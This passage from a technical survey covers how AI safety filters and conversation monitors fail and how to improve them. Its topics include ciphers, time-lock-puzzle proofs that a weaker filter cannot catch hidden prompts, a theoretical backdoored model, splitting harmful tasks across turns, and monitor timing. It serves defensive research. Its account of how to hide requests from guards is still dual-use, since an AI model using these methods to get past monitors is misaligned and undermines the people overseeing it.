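Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a larger version for hate speech, with 20 trained annotators and 41,255 entries over four rounds. Annotators fooled the first model with 54.7% of their entries, and the later models with 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. The models probably improved more than the last two figures suggest, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling them.

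A model trained only on the first round had an F1 of 92 on test entries from that round, but 48 and 52 on entries from the third and fourth. A developer who stopped after one round would not have seen this drop. The model that annotators faced in the fourth round, trained on older datasets and all three previous rounds, scored 76 on that round's entries. Models trained on several rounds were also more consistent than those trained on one, which is a reason to keep old examples when adding new ones.

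Early training rounds helped most in a German project, as they did with HatemojiCheck. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected about 11,000 entries in four rounds and raised their classifier's F1 by 18 to 20 points on two demanding tests. Annotators fooled the first version with 41.3% of their entries, and in the last round they still fooled the classifier with about a third.

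The German team also looked for false alarms, which evaders have no reason to produce. They ran the classifier on a million newspaper sentences, and it flagged 8,056 as hateful. Of the 3,227 flagged sentences that ended up in the dataset, only 48 were hateful. The classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the sentences, but hateful sentences were so rare in the newspapers that nearly every flag was wrong.

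#### Evasion and ordinary change

Training against evaders may not prepare a classifier for ordinary changes in language. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Words changed meaning over this period, as "gammon" did in Britain when it went from a kind of ham to a political insult. Four of the models came from successive rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' training. The one trained for a single round scored 59.8, and those trained for more rounds scored between 55 and 59. Annotators who try to fool a classifier look for its current weaknesses, which may have little to do with how slang later changes.

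Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced words in 341 sentences with recent coinages of the same meaning. This should not have affected the verdicts, but six of the 20 models changed more than 10% of their verdicts. A model's rank on four fixed tests did not predict its rank on the two tests of changing language, with correlations ranging from −0.31 to 0.19. The researchers emphasise the negative correlations, but with only 20 models, every 90% confidence interval included zero, so the data don't show that models with better scores on fixed tests do worse on new language. The models are also old now.

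Newer models are still vulnerable to people who adapt their wording. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that after twelve rounds of feedback, an average of 80.3% of reworded harmful messages got past seven leading language models while remaining readable.

Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models and for checking that an update has not broken anything. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) uses two kinds of test for its moderation model, one with standard wording and one with paraphrases, euphemisms and other disguises. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists tests on existing datasets among the evidence a developer can collect about its safeguards, along with automated robustness tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

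### How quickly a filter learns

A filter that changes often may do better than a larger one that stays the same. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model from the security company Sangfor. Since April 2026, most of its updates have been driven by an automated process, which handled 14 of 15 new kinds of threat in two months without human help. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), but it came to outperform fixed guard models with up to 9 billion on six emerging threats and kept its general performance. This is the company's own account, and the fixed models had no chance to learn about those threats, so the results support frequent updating more than this particular product.

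Quick filter updates also give evaders less reason to create new codes, because the sender has to teach each code to readers before using it. Suppose this takes as much effort as six delivered messages are worth. A filter that starts blocking the code after five messages leaves the sender with a loss, while one that takes a month may let hundreds through. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* similarly argues that moderators benefit when evaders have to rely on formal codes, which take time to develop and explain.

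The advantage is smaller against disguises that people understand without being taught, such as near-copies of Instagram's banned tags. Normalisation helps operators more against these than learning each new variant quickly.

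## Ciphers, and filters weaker than the model they guard

A cipher is an encoding that replaces or rearranges characters by a fixed rule. For example, moving every letter of "meet at noon" one place forward in the alphabet gives "nffu bu oppo". Hardly anyone scrolling through a feed would decode this, so it is useless for reaching the public, but an AI model may read it easily.

### What models can decode

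Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested five 2024 models on texts in nine encodings and scored the models' decoded versions from 0 to 1. On ciphers that shift the alphabet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and GPT-4o 0.96, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. No model scored above 0.07 on modern encryption, which is designed to be unreadable without the key. The models did as badly on Bacon's cipher, a simple scheme from around 1600 that is rare in training data and turns a text into nearly eight times as many tokens.

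Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only the schemes that occur in their training data. Newer models can probably decode more, but still have limits. *Rashid* (2026) describes giving a model text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French with the letters replaced according to an unknown rule. The model consistently guessed that the language was English, and its decoding was close to random.

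A request that the model can't decode does no harm, even if the filter misses it. A model that can decode a request may also refuse it. When Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decode texts in the four easiest encodings, Claude decoded 71% of harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 48% to 42%. Claude seems to have decoded some of the harmful instructions and refused to write them out. However, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that models have also answered encoded requests that their safeguards missed.

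### Unread, or read and allowed

When a guard model allows an encoded request, it may have failed to decode the text, or decoded it and still given the wrong verdict. More training on verdicts could fix the second failure but not the first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to distinguish these failures in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They encoded 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 ways. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher.

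To find out what the guards had decoded, the researchers trained an activation probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state) on plain text and then applied it to the encoded prompts. For one shift cipher, Llama Guard at first appeared to have recognised the harmful content in 77% of cases while blocking none. But the language model Meta built the guard from could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to surface features of the text. The probe's readings passed a conventional significance test for 17 of the 19 encodings on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard, but only 3 and 4 remained after the researchers controlled for length and other shortcuts.

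The clearest surviving case was text with invisible characters between the letters. The guards usually blocked these prompts, but in 7 or 8 out of 100 they labeled them "safe" even though the harmful content was detectable inside the guard. For real ciphers, Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the guards had decoded anything. They also found little sign that either guard blocks text just because it looks encoded.

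### Puzzles that take time to solve

A larger guard model could learn the common ciphers. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, in the worst case, no filter that uses less compute than the model it protects can be made safe against every disguise. Their proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future".

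The maker of a time-lock puzzle chooses a difficulty t and can produce the puzzle and its solution in far fewer than t steps. Anyone else needs about t steps to solve it, and using many computers at once doesn't help much.

The 1996 version uses repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, picks a number r, and publishes n and r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

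the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. A solver who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings one after another. The maker can first replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is a much smaller number.

If p = 11, q = 23, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000, then n = 253 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220. The remainder of 2^1,000,000 when divided by 220 is 56, so the maker only has to compute 2^56 mod 253, which takes seven multiplications and gives 163. A solver following the slow route needs a million squarings. Anyone could factor 253, so real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for large n, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades.

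### The theorem about prompt filters

Ball and colleagues' main result also needs the idea of computational indistinguishability. Two sources of text are indistinguishable to a class of programs if no program in that class can do noticeably better than guessing when it has to tell which source a text came from. For a filter with recall R on disguised harmful prompts and false-positive rate F on innocent ones, this means that

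R ≤ F + δ,

where δ is a small number. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent prompts would catch only about 0.1% of the disguised ones, so it might as well flag prompts at random.

Theorem 1 rests on these assumptions:

1. Innocent prompts come from a generator G, a fairly fast program that everyone knows. Its output is so varied that nobody could list all the prompts.
2. The filter must accept nearly all of G's prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
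3. The filter's developers may put any number of test prompts to the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it is in use.
4. The filter is much faster than the model. If the model can spend about t steps on each token, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some fixed ε below 1.
5. Without the prime factors, nobody can substantially speed up the repeated squaring.
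6. The harmful prompts are short messages from a fixed set that is built into the model.

Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that for any language model M there is an altered model M′, and a sender G′ about as fast as G, with three properties. M′ responds to the sender's disguised version of a harmful prompt almost exactly as M does to the original. M′ almost always behaves like M on innocent prompts. The filter cannot distinguish the sender's disguised prompts from G's innocent ones, except by a small margin δ that shrinks as the cryptographic keys get longer.

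#### How the proof works

A language model writes by making random choices, such as whether the next word is "soup" or "stew". A computer makes these choices using a string of random digits, so the model and the digits together determine the text.

Suppose the hidden message is "meet at noon". The sender makes a time-lock puzzle and encrypts the message using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some further mathematics, the puzzle and the encrypted message together form a string that looks random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. The sender then runs G with this string in place of the random digits. G produces an ordinary question about soup, because it produces ordinary questions whatever random digits it receives.

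M′ reverses the process. It works out which digits would have made G write this question, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and responds to it. If the decryption fails, M′ treats the question as a real one about soup. Recovering the digits is difficult because several strings of digits can lead to the same word. Ball and colleagues designed a sampling method that carries the unused randomness over to later words.

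Suppose a fast filter could tell the sender's soup questions from real ones. Anyone could then quickly find out whether a string was random or contained a puzzle by running G on it and giving the result to the filter. But the assumptions rule out any fast way of recognising the puzzles.

#### Why the filter has to be much faster

A filter with as much time as M′ could recover the digits, solve the puzzle and read the message. The theorem therefore depends on the gap in assumption 4, which must be very large. If ε is one half and t is a trillion, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter ten times faster than the model takes 100 billion steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

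Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in the published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that the gap between filter and model is realistic. Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and a much larger guard would be slow and expensive. They conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This goes further than their proof, which doesn't show that equal spending is necessary or that it would be enough. They also ask how anyone could make sure that a filter as powerful as the model is itself safe.

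### Slower filters and filters on replies

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result that hold against filters that take more time than the model. In one, the sender and the model share a secret key, and no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no practical program) can detect the hidden prompts. This version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, a weaker assumption than time-lock puzzles. Another version uses public-key encryption. The model has a private key for decrypting and a public key that everyone can see, including the filter. In both cases, someone must have built the model to cooperate with malicious senders.

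The result for output filters is that every model M has an altered version M′ and a measure of harm such that the replies of M′ are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the harmless replies of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Here the time-lock puzzle is in the reply, and the measure of harm represents what happens in the world once someone acts on the reply. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain customers.

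*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that if anyone could compute this measure of harm, the measure would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore applies only to harm that is infeasible to recognise by reading the reply, and not to a reply that openly gives dangerous instructions, which a competent filter can recognise.

The problem remains even if the filter can rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark in a text can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can too.

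### Judging programs and encoded replies

The idea that nobody can fully judge a model's output by its meaning is older. Glukhov and colleagues based one argument on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a filter must block any program that ever prints "noon". Someone submits a program that runs another program, P, and then prints "noon". The word appears only if P eventually stops. A filter that was always right could therefore tell whether any program P will stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that judges programs by what they do faces the same problem.

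Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They cite malware detection as evidence that the task is still hard in practice.

The result about reversible transformations does cover texts of limited length. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. If the reader might know that rule, the permitted text might be an encoding of the forbidden one, so the filter must block it too. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter would have to block everything.

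The proof allows any rule, even one that turns "nice weather today" into a complete cake recipe. Such a rule must already contain the recipe, so a reader who has the rule learns nothing new from the message. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real users would need a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the reply in advance, such as ordinary encryption. The model also has to apply the rule correctly, and they note that language models often make mistakes in arithmetic, though a model that can run code makes fewer. Ball and colleagues' construction for outputs doesn't need the user and the model to share a secret, since the user can recover the hidden content given enough time.

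### How far the results reach

Ball and colleagues built M′ to search even questions about soup for hidden puzzles, which no ordinary model does. They acknowledge that this behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that a filter supplied by an outside party should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They also note that attacks that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, as in 2016, when a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but it doesn't show that today's models behave like M′.

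The ciphers that today's models understand also lack the property that makes the theorem so strong, which is that the disguised message looks ordinary, as the question about soup does. "Nffu bu oppo" looks nothing like English, so a simple program can detect that something is wrong even if it can't decode the sentence.

A worst-case theorem also does not show how often filters fail. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested existing filters on both prompts and replies, using 417 harmful requests disguised by various published methods. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter, and the researchers concluded that earlier studies, which had left filters out, may have overestimated the danger.

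That conclusion is a little optimistic, because an operator has to choose particular filters. In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 15% to 37% of the harmful requests got past both of a filter's checks, depending on the method. Running all the filters together would catch more but would also combine their false alarms. The methods were designed to get past the model's own training, not these filters, so people who adapted them to the filters might do better.

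Theorem 1 doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals. A model must decode an encoded request before answering it, which may leave traces in its internal state. *TrajGuard* (2026) monitors that state while the model writes, and reduced the success rate of cipher attacks to about 14% on average across four models. The theorem doesn't guarantee that internal access is enough, but it gives operators a reason to try monitoring internals.

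### Decoding before classifying

The obvious defence is to decode the text first. A filter that receives "nffu bu oppo" can try all 25 shifts and keep the result that looks most like English. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a decoding step to Llama Guard 3. The step reverses shift ciphers and Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits) and translates Zulu into English. They also trained the guard further on disguised harmful prompts.

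With both changes, the share of harmful prompts that the guard blocked rose from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64, from 4.8% to 84.9% for shift ciphers, and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu. The full test had ten kinds of disguise, of which these were three:

| Version of the guard | Harmful prompts blocked, all ten disguises |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% |
| With decoding | 76.2% |
| With further training | 92.3% |
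| With both | 94.1% |

Assuming decoding had no effect on the other seven disguises, it raised detection of the three encodings by about 62 percentage points on average. It required no training and only a few lines of ordinary code.

The result for further training is harder to interpret. To reach 92.3%, that version must have caught at least 74% of the encoded prompts without decoding them first, even if it caught every prompt in the other seven disguises. The guard may have learned to read the encodings, but because the training examples were all harmful, it may only have learned that encoded text is unsafe.

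A test with harmless encoded text could settle this, but Yang and colleagues used only plain English for their 2,000 harmless prompts. The false-positive rate on those prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, or about 9,900 more false flags per million harmless messages. They didn't measure how long decoding takes or how well the guard handles encodings it wasn't designed for.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that was trained on disguised examples instead of using a separate decoder. On the paper's Russian test, the model wrongly flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. Across several rounds of training, changes that reduced one kind of error on disguised text, either false alarms or missed harmful requests, repeatedly increased the other.

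Such learning can be narrow. An early version of the same model missed 67.5% of harmful requests in one cipher, although it had trained on a cipher that differed in only a few letters. After its developers made the two ciphers match and adjusted the mix of training examples, it missed 12.5%. Part of that improvement came from training on the same cipher as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar one.

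A decoder is similarly limited to the rules its developers thought of. A Caesar cipher has only 25 possible shifts, but there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, far too many to try one by one. Programs can use letter frequencies to decode long texts written in a rearranged alphabet, but a three-word message has few letters to count. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier that restores altered spellings before judging a text, warns that its tests show only that the classifier works against disguises its developers could generate, not that it would work against someone who adapts to it. The same warning applies to all these systems.

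### Rejecting unreadable text

A filter could also block whatever it can't read. One way is to measure perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A filter can flag an unfamiliar cipher by its high perplexity, without decoding it. "Meet at noon" has a fairly low perplexity, but "nffu bu oppo", the same phrase with each letter moved forward by one, has a very high one.

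In Yang and colleagues' test, a perplexity filter flagged 28.7% of disguised harmful prompts and 26.8% of harmless ones, which is barely better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the ten disguises used readable English, and the filter presumably did better on ciphers alone. But the harmless prompts it would have blocked were ordinary English instructions. The researchers had set the threshold to keep false alarms within 1%, a limit that evidently didn't hold for these prompts.

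Many people have good reasons to send a chatbot text that looks like nonsense. Programmers paste in error logs and encoded data, and puzzle fans ask for help with ciphers. A filter that treats Zulu as a disguise would also block millions of people from using their native language. Such a filter makes more sense for a toll company's customer-service chatbot, the kind of system Yang and colleagues had in mind, than for a general assistant.

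An operator can go further and allow only texts from an approved list. Glukhov and colleagues describe this as a way to rule out unexpected replies, but it removes most of what makes a language model useful. Blocking unreadable text stops simple ciphers, but it would not stop the question in Ball and colleagues' proof, which looks like an ordinary question.

### Using a stronger filter

A filter as capable as the model could decode whatever the model can. But if checking a message costs as much as answering it, checking every message doubles the operator's bill and makes users wait longer. It is cheaper to send only odd-looking messages to the strong filter. If 2% of messages look odd, the extra cost is about 2%, and messages from programmers and puzzle fans are properly checked instead of automatically refused. This should work well against ciphers that are easy to notice and hard to read.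 Like other filters run in sequence, it fails if the first filter doesn't flag the message.

More computing power doesn't help much if the filter uses it badly. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters increasing numbers of queries to select a safe reply. The measured rate of harmful replies fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. They interpret this as a floor that such filters can't get below. However, they identified harmful replies by keywords, which can also appear in harmless ones, so some of the floor may be measurement error. Several of the filters also relied on simple rules about keywords or length, and giving such a filter more replies to choose from doesn't improve its ability to recognise harm.

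A filter too weak to decode a cipher can sometimes still catch a harmful exchange by checking the model's reply, because the model may answer an encoded request in plain English. This doesn't help if the reply is encoded too.

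## Harmful tasks split across one conversation

A filter that can decode every cipher may still miss a harmful task if the sender splits it across several messages. Anna's friends hid their party plan from her by mentioning Saturday, folding chairs and a bakery in separate messages. She would probably have guessed the plan if she had remembered the whole chat. A monitor that reads a whole conversation has a better chance of detecting a hidden task, but it must decide which combinations of ordinary requests are suspicious.

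Pramod and colleagues write q ⊨ h when fulfilling the request q is enough to achieve the harmful goal h. In this notation, a decomposition is a series of requests for which

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The probability P(h | mₜ) is close to 0 for each message mₜ alone, but P(h | m₁, …, mₜ) approaches 1 as the messages accumulate. The definition still holds if the sender puts unrelated requests between the steps.

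Actual split-up tasks often include a step that is harmful in itself. In about 60% of the tasks for which Pramod and colleagues could label the start of the harm, the AI agent had set out to do something harmful in itself before it turned to the final goal. A monitor could catch those tasks without working out what h was.

Splitting a task also makes the AI model itself less likely to refuse. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that models complied considerably more when simulated users spread the same harmful goal over several turns.

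### Adding up weak clues

Suppose that, before a conversation starts, the odds that the user means harm are 1 to 10,000. Each suspicious request is a clue, and its weight L is how many times likelier the request is from a user who means harm than from one who doesn't. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives

odds after n clues = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

With L = 5 for every clue, the odds grow quickly:

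| Clues | Odds of harmful intent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5 to 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 125 to 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 10,000 | 24% |
| 7 | 78,125 to 10,000 | 89% |

An input-level classifier that is given one clue at a time never gives a score above 0.05%. Averaging its scores over the conversation doesn't help, because the average of five scores of 0.05% is still 0.05%. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that reached the same conclusion about averaging the risk of each turn.

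Real clues, however, are not independent. Someone who asks to borrow folding chairs is more likely than most people to ask about a bakery, whether they are planning a surprise party or an ordinary family lunch. Once Anna knows about the chairs, she learns less from the question about the bakery. If the first clue has a weight of 5 and each of the next four adds a factor of only 1.5, the probability after five clues is about 0.25% instead of 24%. A monitor that multiplied the full weights would greatly overestimate the probability.

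Dependence between requests can also make them stronger evidence together than they are separately. Many people ask for a friend's spare key, and many buy fifty balloons, but few do both in one afternoon unless they are planning a surprise. Splitting up a harmful task produces combinations like this, so a monitor has to judge how the requests fit together as well as how suspicious each one is.

Even if the 24% is calculated correctly, about three out of four such users are innocent. That may justify a closer look, but it is a weak basis for closing someone's account.

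### Guard models that receive every step

*AgentHazard* tested how much guard models gain from seeing more steps. It contains 2,653 harmful tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, each made of steps that look like routine programming or maintenance. The researchers joined the steps into one text and measured what percentage of the tasks each guard flagged:

| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
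|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 4.11 | 11.61 | 22.04 | 27.03 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 2.30 | 5.28 | 11.46 | 16.59 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 1.36 | 3.58 | 9.52 | 15.30 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.87 | 3.51 | 10.32 | 16.21 |

Giving Llama Guard every step of a task raised its recall more than sixfold, but it still missed 73% of the tasks. The largest Qwen3Guard model did no better than the smallest, despite having about 13 times as many parameters, which suggests that training limits these models more than size does.

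Giving the guard more text probably wasn't enough because the text may contain no sentence that breaks a rule. The guard has to infer what the steps would produce together, and most classifiers have little training in this. *Conf-Guard* (2026) points out that they were built to judge a single turn.

The guards in *AgentHazard* also received only the instructions, not the agent's actions. The researchers used another language model to judge those actions. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the agent, this judge labelled 43% to 64% of the full tasks harmful, depending on the software that ran the agent. After the first step alone, it labelled 23% to 34% harmful, while no guard flagged more than 5%. This comparison favours the judge, which was given the harmful goal in advance and could recognise early preparation for it. Still, an agent's actions can reveal much that its instructions leave out.

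#### What the false-positive rates are

*AgentHazard* includes no harmless tasks, so it does not measure false-positive rates. A guard that flagged 27% of all long programming tasks, harmful or not, would get the same score as Llama Guard.

Pramod and colleagues did include harmless conversations, and they let the guards read the agent's messages. At a false-positive rate of up to 10%, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 69% of split-up tasks. Llama Guard 4 flagged 83%, or 89% with a policy written for the test. Qwen3Guard-8B had flagged only 16% in *AgentHazard*, but the tasks were different, and Pramod and colleagues chose a threshold on the guard's underlying score instead of using its ordinary verdict. A guard that seems unable to detect split-up tasks may therefore just have an unsuitable threshold, though lowering it causes more false alarms.

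*Conf-Guard* measures false alarms as the share of harmless conversations that a monitor halts, which is a stricter standard than the share of harmless messages it flags. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will halt nearly 10% of harmless conversations that have 20 user messages (1 − 0.995²⁰).

False-positive rates also vary widely with the choice of harmless conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chats. The share of chats wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and the data used to set its threshold.

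#### When extra text hurts

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two harmful conversations score 8 and 5 and two harmless ones score 6 and 2, the harmful conversation scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

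In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found a case where more context lowered their detector's AUC. The detector uses a model's gradient, which describes how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make an answer beginning with "Sure" more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a text by how closely its gradient matches a stored harmful pattern.

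Sheta and colleagues used 537 harmful conversations written by people and 2,000 real chatbot conversations that they treated as harmless. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.81 when the detector scored each user message separately and kept the highest score. It fell to 0.76 when the detector scored messages in groups of three and 0.74 when it scored them all together. They think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the few revealing ones.

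This doesn't seem to be a general rule. On Qwen2.5-7B, reading everything worked best, though the AUC was only 0.59. Llama Guard 3, which received only the user's messages, scored 0.44 on whole conversations, slightly worse than guessing. The gradient-based detector also did no better than chance on conversations that escalated gradually, partly because the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which an exchange classifier would have read.

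In the study, a threshold that flagged 9% of harmless conversations written by an AI model flagged 91% of real conversations. Some of the real conversations contained attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so not every flag was a mistake. But an operator who had tested the threshold only on artificial conversations would have blocked nearly all the real ones.

### Monitors that reread the conversation

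In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues designed a monitor for split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues describe this sequential monitor as a language model that reads all the user's requests so far. After each new request, it estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal, and it stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested it on DecomposedHarm, a dataset they made by splitting known harmful tasks into innocent-looking requests, which people then checked. The part about AI agents has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences have 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. In each, a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of them.

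In a comparison of ten models, small models with a well-designed prompt did better than reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. The prompts that worked included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Pramod and colleagues could not fully reproduce this when they ran the prompts on newer models and longer transcripts. Given the prompts with examples, Gemma 4 assigned the maximum score to at least 10% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms within their 10% limit. Step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output 49 to 80 times as long, but it raised the AUC by at most 0.036 and lowered it slightly on Qwen3.6.

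A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes much more text than one that checks each message once. Over 20 messages of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20. For n messages, the total is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the amount of text the monitor reads.

#### Unrelated requests between the steps

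If Anna's friends also discuss football and homework in the group chat, she has no reason to think a party less likely. In the Bayesian calculation, a request has a weight of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged if harmful and innocent users make it equally often. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that putting random harmless requests between the steps of a harmful task made the task harder to recognise.

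Pramod and colleagues repeated the test and found a small effect. They inserted a harmless request into each gap between steps with 50% probability. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for every monitor that could meet the 10% limit, and with Gemma 4 as the monitor, the AUC changed by at most 0.012. Their monitors were newer models, and their test was easier than that of Chen and colleagues, who had put an unrelated request after every step. Unrelated text also makes a conversation longer, so rereading it takes more compute even when the monitor still detects the harmful task.

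### When the monitor raises the alarm

Chen and colleagues gave a monitor credit for any flag at or before the request that made the goal achievable. A flag on the first message therefore earned full credit, even if nothing suspicious had happened yet. Pramod and colleagues asked whether monitors flag a conversation at the right moment.

They built about 6,200 transcripts of conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools, and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. Nearly half the transcripts concern a different threat, prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email. The rest use the requests from DecomposedHarm.

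For each harmful transcript, they define a harm window

W = [E, O_exec],

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and O_exec is the action that carries out the overall goal. If t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the aim is to maximise

P(t* is in W | harmful conversation),

while flagging no more than 10% of harmless conversations.

Suppose Anna hates surprise parties and an AI agent is helping her friends plan one for her. The agent looks up bakeries in message 3. In message 9 it says it will copy her private address book, and in message 21 it sends invitations to everyone in it. The harm window runs from message 9 to message 21. A flag at message 3 would be too early because people look up bakeries all the time, and by message 22 the invitations have already been sent.

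The table shows four of the monitors, all using Gemma 4. The last column uses a threshold chosen in advance on separate conversations. The two columns before it use the threshold that scored best on the test itself for each measure, which slightly inflates their results.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window | In window, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
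| Agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging the overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly improved detection. The monitor that was given one message at a time still did fairly well, probably because its input included the agent's actions as well as the user's requests.

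The monitors did much worse on timing than on detection, and the one with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four. This was partly because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, just outside the window. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags on the agent's messages, its share in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

#### Whether an early flag is a mistake

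Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and at most 3% came too late. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking for information about a target. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no apparent basis.

Counting most of these early flags as failures seems harsh. An operator who stops a fraud at the drafting stage has prevented it, and the monitors raised these flags while staying within the false-alarm limit. Pramod and colleagues say the early flags make the monitors look worse calibrated than they are. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the quotation monitor's score from 50% to 63%.

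The better argument against early flags is that harmless users prepare in similar ways to harmful ones. Someone drafting a fake phishing email for a staff training course, for example, could begin much as a fraudster does. The harmless conversations in the test were ordinary multi-step tasks, and many of them presumably looked nothing like preparation for a crime.

Pramod and colleagues came closer to testing this with transcripts in which the agent followed a harmful conversation up to the first harmful step and then refused. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these transcripts on most models, well above the 10% limit. The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82–99% on most models, and it often treated the refusal as strong evidence of harm. The users in these transcripts had a harmful goal, so the flags were false alarms only in that the agent was about to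 stop anyway.

A monitor could handle early evidence better by reporting more than one level of concern. *TRACE* (2026) uses a scale that distinguishes a conversation heading in a harmful direction from one in which a helpful answer to the current message would itself be harmful. An operator could watch the first kind more closely and block only the second. *Cognitive Firewall* describes TurnGate, a monitor that reads the history and the model's proposed reply and is trained to block the earliest turn that would enable harm.

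#### How much a flag is worth

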